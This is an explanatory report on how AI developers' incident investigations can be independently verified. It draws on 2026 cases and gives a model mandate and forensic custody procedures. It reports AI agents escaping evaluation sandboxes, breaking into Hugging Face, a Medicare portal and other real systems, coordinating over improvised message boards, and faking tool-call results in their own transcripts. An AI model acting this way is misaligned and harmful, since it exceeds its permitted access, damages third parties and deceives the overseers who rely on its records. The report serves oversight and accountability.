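# Independent verification of incident investigations that AI developers commission

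## What is investigated, by whom, and what it means to verify it

When an AI system breaks into computers without permission, or an intruder breaks into the company that built the system, an incident investigation has to establish what happened, how and why it happened, and what damage it did. AI developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, usually lead these investigations themselves and engage outside people or firms to help. In this report, a contracted analyst is any such outsider, whether or not the developer pays them.

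The developer holds nearly all the evidence, chooses the analysts and has the most to lose from the findings. Often it also decides whether anyone else learns of the incident. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament in October 2026 that reporting breaches by their own AI systems was at their discretion. A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could bias an analyst's judgement, whether or not it does, so a conflict does not by itself make a finding false. But a biased investigation can produce a report as convincing as an honest one. Verification therefore means testing an investigation's claims against evidence, not just finding its report plausible. An independent reviewer is someone who checks an investigation and whose conclusions the developer cannot decide.

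### Three cases from 2026

The largest case began at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, on a very large number of agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, and takes a series of actions towards a task. OpenAI meant to keep these agents in sandboxes, closed environments without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out through Artifactory, a store of software packages they could reach, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

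Hugging Face, the victim, published first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, when the company knew that a system of autonomous agents had attacked it but not whose agents they were. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The next day its staff linked the alert to the attack, and on 21 July the company disclosed the incident publicly. It engaged CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, "to validate key findings". It also hosted two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

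OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs. In each, Claude was playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's instructions stated that there was no internet access. But a misconfiguration in the environment of Irregular, an outside company that builds such evaluations, had left the connection open, and Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations.

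On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which its staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and reported no other case of similar or greater severity. It also announced a signed agreement under which METR would investigate all four incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's 5 November report on Anthropic concerns the speed of the company's research and is separate from that investigation.

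The Australian case was much smaller and took about three months to become public. On 19 June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails that a minister tabled in parliament, shows that OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported on 24 September that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. The government ordered a rapid review and released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November. It did not release the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal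 Law Changes* (2026), a blog post that cites the Guardian on this point.

| Incident | Who investigated | Who engaged them | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | OpenAI's own staff | OpenAI | Disclosure on 21 July; technical report in August |
| Hugging Face intrusion | CrowdStrike | OpenAI, which also retained it to assist outside lawyers | A description of its role in OpenAI's report |
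| Hugging Face intrusion | METR with Redwood Research | OpenAI, without a fee | METR's report of 26 August |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face with outside forensic specialists | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July |
| Four Claude incidents, the earliest in January 2026 | Anthropic, in collaboration with Irregular | Anthropic | Disclosure on 30 July; longer assessment on 9 September |
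| Four Claude incidents | METR | Anthropic, by signed agreement | Announcement of the agreement on 9 September |
| Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 | OpenAI's security team | OpenAI | Email to Services Australia on 10 September |
| Medicare portal | Services Australia | Itself | Emails and messages, tabled on 23 November |
| Medicare portal | Six government bodies | Australian government | 18 recommendations on 10 November, without the findings |

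### What each party can see

The developer's own responders know the systems and can get the records within hours, but they may be investigating their colleagues or themselves. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious network activity. OpenAI disclosed that responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and that the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Anyone giving a full account of the July attack also has to judge that advice.

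A forensic firm brings trained examiners and experience of other intrusions. Its position depends on who instructs it and why. At OpenAI, CrowdStrike both validated findings and assisted the company's outside lawyers. Work for lawyers can fall under legal privilege, the right to withhold lawyers' advice or material prepared for litigation from opponents and courts, so the firm doing it may know a good deal that it can never publish.

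Irregular's position in the Anthropic case was more awkward. An evaluation contractor knows how it configured the test environment, and the developer may not, so an investigation can hardly proceed without the contractor's help. But in this case the fault was in the configuration. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and carried out its review with Irregular. It also mentioned that Irregular was conducting its own investigation.

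Research bodies such as METR know how models behave and reason, and OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research for that expertise, not to retrace the intrusion through its network. METR listed the extent of the security compromise and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and investigation among the matters outside its remit. METR's researchers could not query OpenAI's systems directly, so they requested datasets, which OpenAI supplied.

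Victims matter to verification because they keep records that the developer does not control. Before Hugging Face knew that OpenAI was involved, it had logged more than 17,000 events from the attack, brought in forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Other victims could contribute much less. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure, the two that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed nothing. Services Australia received its first notice twelve weeks after the breach, in an inbox meant for tips from the public.

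Public authorities can sometimes compel answers, which investigators invited by a developer cannot do, but they may also have interests of their own. For example, Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered, was one of the six bodies that ran the Australian review. The *Terms of Reference*, issued by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), give the subject as "Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident", which suggests that the review was more about the government's own response than about OpenAI's systems.

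### What there is to test

Some of the evidence is the same kind found in any computer intrusion. A log is a system's record of events such as logins, network connections or commands. A forensic image is an exact copy of a disk, memory or storage volume. Others can confirm that it matches the original by comparing hashes, which are short values computed from the data that change if the data change. The chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it.

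Incidents that involve agents add a further record, the transcript, which contains the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results from one agent's run. METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. If the model still exists, investigators can also resample, which means running the model again from a chosen point in a transcript to see what else it would have done. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and in July the company counted this in the model's favour. When Anthropic later resampled the run, the model continued the attack in most of the repeats, and the company concluded that the good outcome might have been luck.

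Examiners verify claims one at a time, and confirming one claim can make another seem more credible even though nobody has tested it. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI wrote that its agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and that its own review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. Information Age reported that the agency's cybersecurity team had confirmed the vulnerability by 15 September. This supports the first statement but not the second, because the vulnerability shows only what an intruder could have done. To find out what the agent did, an examiner needs the server's logs or the agent's transcript, and preferably both.

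### Four arrangements that go by the name "independent"

Companies and journalists use the word "independent" for arrangements that support different conclusions. In the most limited one, a firm hired by the developer confirms selected findings, as CrowdStrike did for OpenAI. A reader may conclude from this that people with forensic skill examined some of the developer's claims. To conclude more, the reader has to know which claims they examined, what evidence they used and what they found, ideally from the firm itself. The selection is the weak point, because even an honest firm cannot correct a finding that its client did not show it.

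An outsider may instead review a finished report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although the document they reviewed was a general risk assessment, not an incident report. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal text and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Such a review can show that the conclusions follow from the facts as the developer stated them, but not that those facts are right or complete. A reviewer who had only Anthropic's July text on its incidents could have questioned the reasoning in it, but would have had no way to notice that the company had failed to search some transcripts.

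METR and Redwood Research went further in the Hugging Face case, using the evidence to answer a set of questions. An investigation's scope is the questions, dates, systems and models that it may cover. Here the scope was seven questions, agreed with OpenAI on 29 July, and a window of dates that OpenAI defined. Six of the questions had close counterparts in a framework that METR had published earlier, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI could redact non-public information but did not have editorial control, which is the power to decide what a report says beyond correcting facts or removing sensitive details. A contracted analyst who gives up that power is no longer an independent reviewer.

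Readers can treat the seven answers as the judgement of outsiders who examined the underlying material, with the gaps they describe, but not as certification of OpenAI's own report. METR stated that its researchers did not see that report before publication and that confirming its claims was out of scope. In effect, they ran a small investigation alongside OpenAI's. The two reports agree on important points, such as that an unreleased research model did most of the attacking. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both reports rely on OpenAI's records and OpenAI used the outsiders' work to inform its own analysis.

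In a full reinvestigation, the outside investigator chooses the questions, collects evidence directly from the systems and tests each earlier finding, including those the developer would rather leave alone. Readers can then conclude that the findings that pass are supported by evidence the developer did not select, although some evidence may have been lost before the investigator arrived. None of the published work on the three cases goes this far. The terms of the agreement between Anthropic and METR come closest. According to Anthropic, METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR deems necessary, but both must agree to an extension.

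## Commissioning the investigation: questions, dates and access

The parties settle most of the limits on an outside investigation before the investigator has seen any evidence. At that stage, the developer knows far more about the incident than the investigator does, and the developer can decline to sign. The best-documented agreement so far is the one METR reached with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms in general, so readers can consider the findings together with the conditions of the investigation. Every commissioning agreement should include at least that permission.

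### The client and the questions

The client hires the investigator, receives the report and can end the work. A developer's security team knows the systems and can hire an investigator quickly, but the investigator may have to judge decisions made by the team that hired it. If the company's lawyers hire the investigator, legal privilege may keep the findings from the public. A committee of the board is further removed from the people under scrutiny and can order managers to produce records, which makes it the better client when staff decisions may have contributed to the incident. Victims can also commission investigations, as Hugging Face did, but they cannot give the investigator access to the developer's systems.

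OpenAI has since given its board a limited role. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sets out the terms on which the lab would examine OpenAI's tests of model behaviour. If the two disagree over access, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but OpenAI still decides what Transluce sees. The committee also receives the findings without redactions.

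The next choice is between a fixed list of questions and an open mandate. An investigator can answer a short list in days, and both sides know when the work is finished. An open mandate takes longer but lets the investigator pursue something nobody expected. METR and OpenAI chose a list:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them internally, used them only for testing or never intended them for production?
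2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did different instances of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, contribute to the misbehaviour?

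All seven questions concern the agents or the test, not what OpenAI's staff knew or decided. For example, they don't cover the on-call staff's advice on 27 June that there was no need to stop the flagged run, even though the investigation's dates include that day.

OpenAI proposed the last question, which proved useful. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and METR found that an impossible task led agents to look for ways to cheat. However, the question also shifts attention from the model or the company to the test. A developer may reasonably propose questions as long as the report identifies which ones it proposed, as METR's did.

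Investigators negotiate from a stronger position if they have already published their usual questions. METR published its questions the day before it signed, so outsiders can tell which topics were dropped. Developers also publish agendas. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had named four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work.

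### Dates and systems

OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and explained both. It said that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the company's package store, on 26 June, and that the agents made their final meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. The end date has outside support because Hugging Face also reports cutting off access that day, and the transcripts METR read are consistent with it. METR had to rely on OpenAI for the start date because the terms of the investigation did not let it check for earlier cases.

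These boundaries are sensible for the attack itself, but the behaviour behind it started earlier and continued afterwards. OpenAI said in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that they kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. Both were outside METR's scope.

The end date also weakened findings about events before it. METR found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its own transcript by 13 July. But agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems over the following six days, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. METR had no transcripts from those days, so it could not rule out that agents had altered the records in the meantime. A mandate should set one end date for the events and a later one for the evidence, which should run until someone has secured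 the last relevant record.

The parties also have to decide which systems and targets to include. METR looked at intermediate targets that agents attacked on the way to Hugging Face, but whether the same agents used the message board to attack anyone else was out of scope. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents, which is a reason to make the scope wide.

### Time, data and tools

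The original plan gave METR two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. In its first draft, METR wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions because it had too little time and did not know how complete its data were. OpenAI invited the team back for 5 and 6 August, and again for 15 and 16 August with a much fuller set of transcripts. METR discovered only during the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of the tool calls in their transcripts. It also learned then that "PHASEONE", which the team had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was part of an agent's name.

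METR could not insist on either extension, but it could describe the gaps in its draft, and OpenAI issued its second and third invitations in response to gaps METR had described. On 3 August METR had asked for broader data but offered to proceed without them if it could explain what was missing. OpenAI at first accepted that offer because collecting the data would take substantial extra time. It reversed that decision after its own check confirmed that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The right to publish limitations is therefore valuable even to an investigator with little other power.

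A quick first report is still useful, provided the parties also plan a second. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation after a fuller study. It said that wanting to disclose promptly had constrained the first analysis.

The main choice about data is whether investigators search the developer's records directly or ask the developer to deliver them. With direct access, investigators can look for records the developer has not thought to offer or would prefer to withhold. Delivery on request exposes fewer secrets and interferes less with staff who are still containing the incident, but what investigators receive then depends on the developer's searches. METR received data on request. A practical compromise is for the investigator to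 write the search and watch the developer's staff run it.

METR also could not query the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. These restrictions have an obvious security reason, but they ruled out resampling. A mandate can include a request for supervised runs on an isolated system instead.

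The agreement needs a separate clause on analysis tools. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). At first, filters meant to block hacking requests interfered with the work. OpenAI gave METR a version without the filters, which METR called crucial. By the third visit, OpenAI had also raised the processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

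### What the exclusions rule out

The agreement limited the investigation to the seven questions. Three of the omitted topics came from METR's own published list: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be addressed. Readers therefore cannot use the investigation to draw conclusions about the excluded topics.

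| Outside METR's scope | What METR's report cannot establish |
|---|---|
| Extent of the security compromise | How many systems, credentials or records the agents reached |
| Effectiveness of safeguards | Whether OpenAI's controls were adequate, or whether the filters it had switched off for the test would have stopped the attack |
| OpenAI's investigation | Whether OpenAI looked in the right places and reported accurately |
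| Planned remediation | Whether the fixes would prevent a repeat |
| Similar incidents and unrelated targets | Whether the attack was a one-off |
| Behaviour in other circumstances | How much harm the agents would have been willing to do |
| Origins in training | Why the models behaved this way and how to change it |
| Events before 26 June and after 13 July | When the behaviour began and what the agents did next inside OpenAI |

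These gaps are not evidence for or against OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". METR's report neither supports nor undermines the figure of 80, and OpenAI cannot cite the report as evidence that the attack was isolated.

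Some of the exclusions kept METR from following leads it had already found. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate with each other in certain cases. This might explain why so many of them followed requests from strangers on a message board, but METR's terms did not let it investigate. Asking about the training might not have revealed the cause. Anthropic searched its own training data for the source of one model's biased reasoning and found no single cause, but its readers at least know that it checked.

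An agreement therefore needs a procedure for widening the scope when evidence leads outside it. The weakest version leaves the decision to the developer. Transluce accepted this with OpenAI, but it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If widening the scope requires mutual agreement, as extensions of time do between Anthropic and METR, either side can still block it. The most useful version lets the investigator follow connected events by default and requires the developer to give written reasons for any refusal.

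### The agreements compared

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as the first four. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside models. Embedded assessors work on a company's premises with some of its internal material. They assess models and safeguards rather than reconstruct incidents, but they have to negotiate the same kinds of terms as incident investigators.

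The table below uses METR's, Anthropic's and Transluce's accounts of their own agreements. The other November terms come from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, as quoted at length in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from the magazine Mother Jones, which gave details of Apollo's terms.

| Agreement | Subject and time | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and OpenAI, July | Seven questions on the Hugging Face attack; two days on site, later six | Datasets on request; nine researchers interviewed in some depth | No direct access to infrastructure; main model unavailable; OpenAI set the dates |
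| METR and Anthropic, September | Four Claude incidents; eight weeks | Transcripts from beyond the incident window; staff may share confidential information | Extension needs both sides' agreement |
| METR and OpenAI, November | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Saved versions of the model, training and test transcripts, monitoring records | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope |
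| Apollo Research and OpenAI, November | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour, researchers | OpenAI chooses the staff and may withhold material as infeasible to supply, insecure or proprietary |
| Transluce and OpenAI, November | Quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, its tests for behaviour such as deception; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI decides on further access; no published results on internal-only models |
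| Goodfire and OpenAI, November | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internals of OpenAI's models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

As announced, Anthropic's terms are the broadest for investigating an incident, since METR did not report having either kind of access at OpenAI in July. But METR's account of the access Anthropic gave it will be better evidence than the announcement.

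OpenAI's November terms improve on July's in one respect, which is that METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and revise its searches as it learns more. However, thezvi pointed out that METR had asked to examine internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as its example, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce wrote that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

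### Was the scope too narrow?

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that in a truly independent investigation OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what assessors examine, or set different terms for each assessor. The magazine also quoted a standard METR had proposed in October, under which outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. METR's July investigation fell well short of this standard, as do the November assessments.

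OpenAI had real reasons to set limits in July. Its own investigation was still under way, and the people who could explain the data were also dealing with the attack. The company had just lost control of part of its infrastructure, so giving more people access to it would have added to the risk. Its records also contained details of how it trains and runs its models, which competitors would like to know.

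These reasons justify fewer limits on the investigation than they first appear to. The pressure of a live response lasts for weeks, so it does not explain why OpenAI's remediation should stay out of scope permanently. Security concerns support vetting the investigators and keeping them on company premises and devices, but do not require excluding the extent of the compromise. Trade secrets are mainly a reason to redact the published report, since an investigator can read confidential material without publishing it.

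The better argument for a narrow scope is speed. METR's team was on site eight days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and the two sides probably could not have agreed on a full reinvestigation in that time. METR considered it very valuable to bring in outside researchers early, and worried about discouraging other developers from inviting them at all. The narrow terms were therefore defensible as a first phase, but the agreement's weakness was that it set no date for returning to the questions it left out.

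### Access to staff

Employees can tell an investigator which records exist, how a dataset was compiled and what worried people at the time. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. METR could not get this background from its transcripts, which were nearly all from July.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, similarly said of the November assessments that employees "help you find your blind spots". She objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read Slack, which OpenAI's employees use to message each other.

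Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so that employee cannot raise a concern quietly. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although thezvi's quotations show that Apollo may report a refusal to confirm. This second rule keeps rumour out of the findings, but it also allows OpenAI to block true statements that have no other source.

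According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and can seek official statements about things they hear informally.

A dispute over dismissals has made investigators' access to staff more sensitive. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. The company said it dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information in an outside safety collaboration.

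The researchers emphasise OpenAI's own reluctance to share. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with the company over small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from that promise and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

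Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI's concerns what the researchers disclosed and the researchers' concerns what the company was willing to disclose. Judging the dismissals would require knowing what information the researchers passed on and what their instructions allowed. thezvi left open whether OpenAI was justified but thought its actions could discourage other employees from speaking to outsiders.

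That risk exists whoever is right, because an employee who is unsure what is allowed will tend to say less. With a written release issued before the first interview, staff would know what they may share and with whom. The release would also protect the company, since anyone who went beyond it would be breaking a clear rule. Anthropic's announcement that its employees may share confidential information with METR is a step towards such a release. Staff also need a promise that the company will not punish them for sharing what they are allowed to share.

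### A model mandate

The clauses below start from the broadest terms in these agreements and add protections against the problems described above. They are meant for a company that is engaging an independent reviewer after a serious incident. The time periods are suggestions.

1. A board committee engages the reviewer and receives each draft at the same time as management. Only the committee can end the engagement, and it must publish its reasons.
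2. The reviewer will establish what happened, how and why, and with what damage. The questions include the extent of the compromise, the performance of safeguards, the decisions of staff and the quality of the company's own investigation. The reviewer may add questions, and the report will state who proposed each one.
3. The review covers events from the first known sign of the behaviour or intrusion until containment. It covers the handling of evidence until the company has secured the last relevant record.
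4. The review covers every model, system, contractor and outside target with a part in the incident. The reviewer may also search for similar incidents elsewhere in the company.
5. The reviewer delivers preliminary findings after two weeks and then has at least eight more weeks. The reviewer may extend the work once, by four weeks, by giving written reasons.
6. The company preserves all relevant records from the day of signing. It gives the reviewer read-only access to them or runs the reviewer's searches while the reviewer watches. It lists whatever it withholds, with the reason.
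7. The company keeps a copy of every model involved and lets the reviewer run it on an isolated system. It also supplies enough computing capacity to analyse the records, and tools that do not refuse to process them.
8. The reviewer chooses whom to interview, and managers do not attend. Any employee may contact the reviewer directly. The company releases staff in writing from their duty of confidentiality towards the reviewer and will not penalise anyone who relies on that release.
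9. If evidence points beyond the agreed scope, the reviewer informs the committee and continues unless the committee objects in writing within five working days. The reviewer may publish the request and the objection.
10. The company may vet the reviewer's staff for security risks and conflicts of interest, and may require them to work on its premises and devices. It must give reasons for rejecting anyone.
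11. The reviewer decides what the report says. The company may request redactions only on grounds listed in the contract and may delay publication only until a fixed date, so that it can repair weaknesses. The report will describe the scope, the access, any refusals and who paid for the work.

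## Preserving forensic images, logs and the chain of custody

When METR signed its agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, OpenAI had already spent nine days cleaning and rebuilding the systems that its agents had broken into. Outside reviewers usually arrive this late. By then the computers' memory has changed, some logs may have expired and responders may have wiped infected machines. The quality of the evidence therefore depends mostly on what the developer's staff did in the first hours. A reviewer can check that work if the staff kept records, but can't redo it.

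The current incident response guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), gives only the general requirement that organisations record what their investigators do and preserve the integrity and provenance of those records and of the incident data. The techniques are in NIST's older *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006). *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), better known as RFC 3227, sets out the order in which to collect evidence. The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) covers how the first people on the scene should handle evidence. One of its principles is auditability, which means that an independent assessor can evaluate what the responders did.

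### The procedure in order

1. Freeze deletion. Someone with authority over all the affected systems orders staff to suspend automatic deletion, the overwriting of old logs and the routine disposal of backups. The order should also cover encryption keys, because nobody can read an encrypted disk once its key is gone.

2. Capture what disappears first. RFC 3227 starts with the processor's registers and cache, followed by memory, running processes and network tables, then temporary files, and only then disks. Memory can contain passwords and programs that an intruder never saved to disk. Containers, the isolated packages in which many cloud programs run, are also urgent because their temporary files usually vanish when they are removed. Brezinski and Killalea advise against shutting a machine down before collecting this evidence. They also advise against trusting the programs on it, which the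 intruder may have replaced.

3. Image disks or snapshot cloud volumes. For a physical disk, the examiner attaches a write blocker, a device that prevents any change to the original, and copies every bit, including the remains of deleted files. An ordinary backup copies only the files that the system lists. In the cloud, responders take a snapshot, which is a copy of a volume (a virtual disk) as it was at one moment. A snapshot doesn't include memory or temporary disks inside the host machine.

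4. Export the logs. Responders copy them in their original format, along with the settings that determined what each system recorded and for how long. They note each clock's time zone and error. The cloud provider's audit log is especially useful because it can show who created, changed or deleted a volume or snapshot.

5. Hash everything. Responders hash each image and log file as soon as the copy exists, and store the hashes somewhere that neither the intruder nor the people under investigation can change.

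6. Record each transfer. Responders enter each handover in a custody register, along with how each holder stored the item.

7. Work only on copies. The first image stays sealed. Analysts make a working copy, confirm that its hash matches and examine that copy.

Preservation can conflict with containment, since leaving a machine running to preserve its memory may allow an intruder to continue. Responders can often disconnect the machine from the network and leave it switched on, although RFC 3227 warns that some malicious programs destroy evidence when they lose their connection. If the machine is virtual (simulated on a shared physical computer), they can often pause it and copy its memory from outside. If even these measures are too dangerous, shutting the machine down is reasonable, but responders should record what evidence they gave up and why. Disks seldom present this conflict, because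 a cloud snapshot usually takes moments to start and finishes in the background.

### Hashes and chained logs

SHA-256 is the usual choice of hash function, and nobody knows a practical way to construct different data with the same SHA-256 value. Older forensic tools may still use the hash function MD5. Researchers can make two different files with the same MD5 value, so a reviewer should not rely on it where someone might have tampered with the evidence.

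Hashing a whole log file protects the file only from that moment on. A busy server adds records all the time, and an intruder may want to remove just one. A chained log protects each record as the server writes it, by including the previous hash in the next one:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the record at position i, and the two bars mean that the server joins the two pieces of data end to end. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record.

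A toy function makes the effect easy to check by hand. Suppose H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds a number that represents the record (here, its time) and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 500.

| Position | Record | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:05, user logs in | 7 × 500 + 905 = 4405 | 405 |
| 2 | 09:12, user deletes a folder | 7 × 405 + 912 = 3747 | 747 |
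| 3 | 09:20, user copies a file | 7 × 747 + 920 = 6149 | 149 |
| 4 | 09:31, user logs out | 7 × 149 + 931 = 1974 | 974 |

An intruder deletes the 09:12 record. When the reviewer recalculates the chain, the file copy comes directly after the login, so the calculation is 7 × 405 + 920 = 3755, and the last three digits are 755. The log contains 149 at that point, so the check fails.

An intruder who controls the server can recalculate all the later hashes. The file copy then gets the hash 755 and the logout 216, and the shortened log is consistent again. To catch this, someone outside the server must already have the original final hash, 974. That outside copy also reveals whether anyone has cut records off the end of the log, which the chain alone does not. If the server sends its latest hash to an outside holder every minute, an intruder can rewrite at most the last minute of records without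 being caught.

Even a perfect chain does not show that a record was true when the server wrote it. The clock may have been wrong, or an intruder may have fed the log false information, as agents in the Hugging Face case did when they faked the results of some commands. A chain also omits events the server never logged.

A hash cannot show whether data changed before someone calculated it. If an intruder edits a disk on Monday and the responders hash it on Tuesday, the hash will match the edited version. A hash also carries no date, so a developer could change a volume in August, hash it and label the result "July". Depositing the hash with an outsider on the day it is calculated prevents such backdating. The hash of a large volume reveals practically nothing about its contents, but short, predictable records need a secret random value added before hashing, because otherwise an outsider could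 guess the text and check the guess against the hash.

### Reading a custody register

The register below is an invented example that follows one two-terabyte volume from a developer's package server to an independent reviewer. The hashes are shortened to eight characters, but a real register needs all 64.

| Time (UTC) | Action | Person responsible | Location | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 14:10 | Detached volume E-014 from the server | A. Ortiz, developer's security team; witness B. Lind | Developer's cloud account | None |
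| 3 March, 14:25 | Took a snapshot | A. Ortiz; witness B. Lind | Separate evidence account | None |
| 3 March, 17:40 | Made an image from the snapshot and hashed it; emailed the hash to the board committee | C. Novak, forensic firm | Separate evidence account | 9f3a61c2 |
| 4 March, 09:15 | Copied the image to an encrypted drive, hashed the copy and handed it over | C. Novak to D. Rao, independent reviewer | Reviewer's safe, seal 20418 | 9f3a61c2 |
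| 4 March, 11:00 | Broke the seal, made a working copy and hashed it | D. Rao | Offline computer; drive back in safe | 9f3a61c2 |
| 9 March, 16:30 | Hashed the drive again and resealed it | D. Rao | Reviewer's safe, seal 20419 | 9f3a61c2 |

This register has two gaps. The drive was in the safe without a seal from 4 to 9 March, but the image's hash was the same afterwards, so nobody had changed the image, although somebody could have read it. The gap on 3 March is more serious because more than three hours passed between the snapshot and the first hash, and the register cannot rule out that somebody replaced the snapshot in that time. The reviewer would ask for the cloud provider's audit log for those hours.

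A reviewer can ask the same questions of any register:

1. Who could change the original between the incident and the first entry?
2. How long after the copy did someone calculate the first hash, and who had access in the meantime?
3. Does someone outside the developer hold that hash, with a date?
4. Can the reviewer recalculate the hash from the data now, and does it match?
5. Does every handover name both the giver and the receiver, and do the times agree with the audit log?
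6. If an item contains only part of an original, what search produced it, and does the original still exist?
7. Did anyone whose own decisions are under investigation ever have sole control of the item?

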